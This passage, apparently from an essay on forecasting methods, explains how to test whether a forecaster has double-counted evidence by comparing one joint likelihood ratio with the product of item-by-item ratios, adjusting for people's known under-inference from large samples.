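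The log fails when she doesn't know that two reports share a source, as when the evaluator never says whose data it used. Its column for what each entry rests on works like the reminder that helped Enke and Zimmermann's participants, but those participants knew where their messages came from.

### One ratio for all the evidence

A forecaster who has kept no log can still make a cruder check. She gives one likelihood ratio for everything she has learned since some date, and a separate ratio for each item. The tester compares the single ratio with the product of the separate ones. In the example with the laboratory and the evaluator, if she gives each report a ratio of 3 but the two together a ratio of 3.6, the product of 9 overstates the evidence by a factor of 2.5.

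Published probabilities are enough to start the check, because they imply a combined ratio. A forecaster who went from 5% to 10%, 20% and 40% multiplied her odds by 2.1, 2.3 and 2.7. Each step looks modest, but together they multiplied her odds by 12.7 (own arithmetic). The tester can ask her whether everything she learned in that time was 12.7 times as probable if the event is coming as if it isn't. If she finds that absurd, at least one of her steps was too large. If she finds it reasonable, she may simply have had strong evidence.

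People infer far too little from large samples, so a forecaster asked for one joint ratio will tend to put it below the product of her separate ratios, even when every item is independent. The formula that Augenblick and his colleagues fitted to card-drawing experiments gives a rough size for this gap. Ten independent items, each with a true ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of 58. A person who follows the formula would judge each item at about 1.56, for a product of 84, but would judge the whole set at about 13 (own calculation, applying the formula to a task nobody has used it for). A tester would find that the product was more than six times the joint ratio and wrongly suspect repeated counting.

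He can measure this tendency beforehand by giving the forecaster invented signals that she knows to be independent, about as many and as strong as her real evidence, and comparing her joint ratio with the product. If her gap on the invented signals is sixfold, a sixfold gap on her AI evidence is not evidence of shared sources. She should also give the joint ratio before she sees the product, and preferably without looking at her current forecast, since either number would pull her answer toward it.
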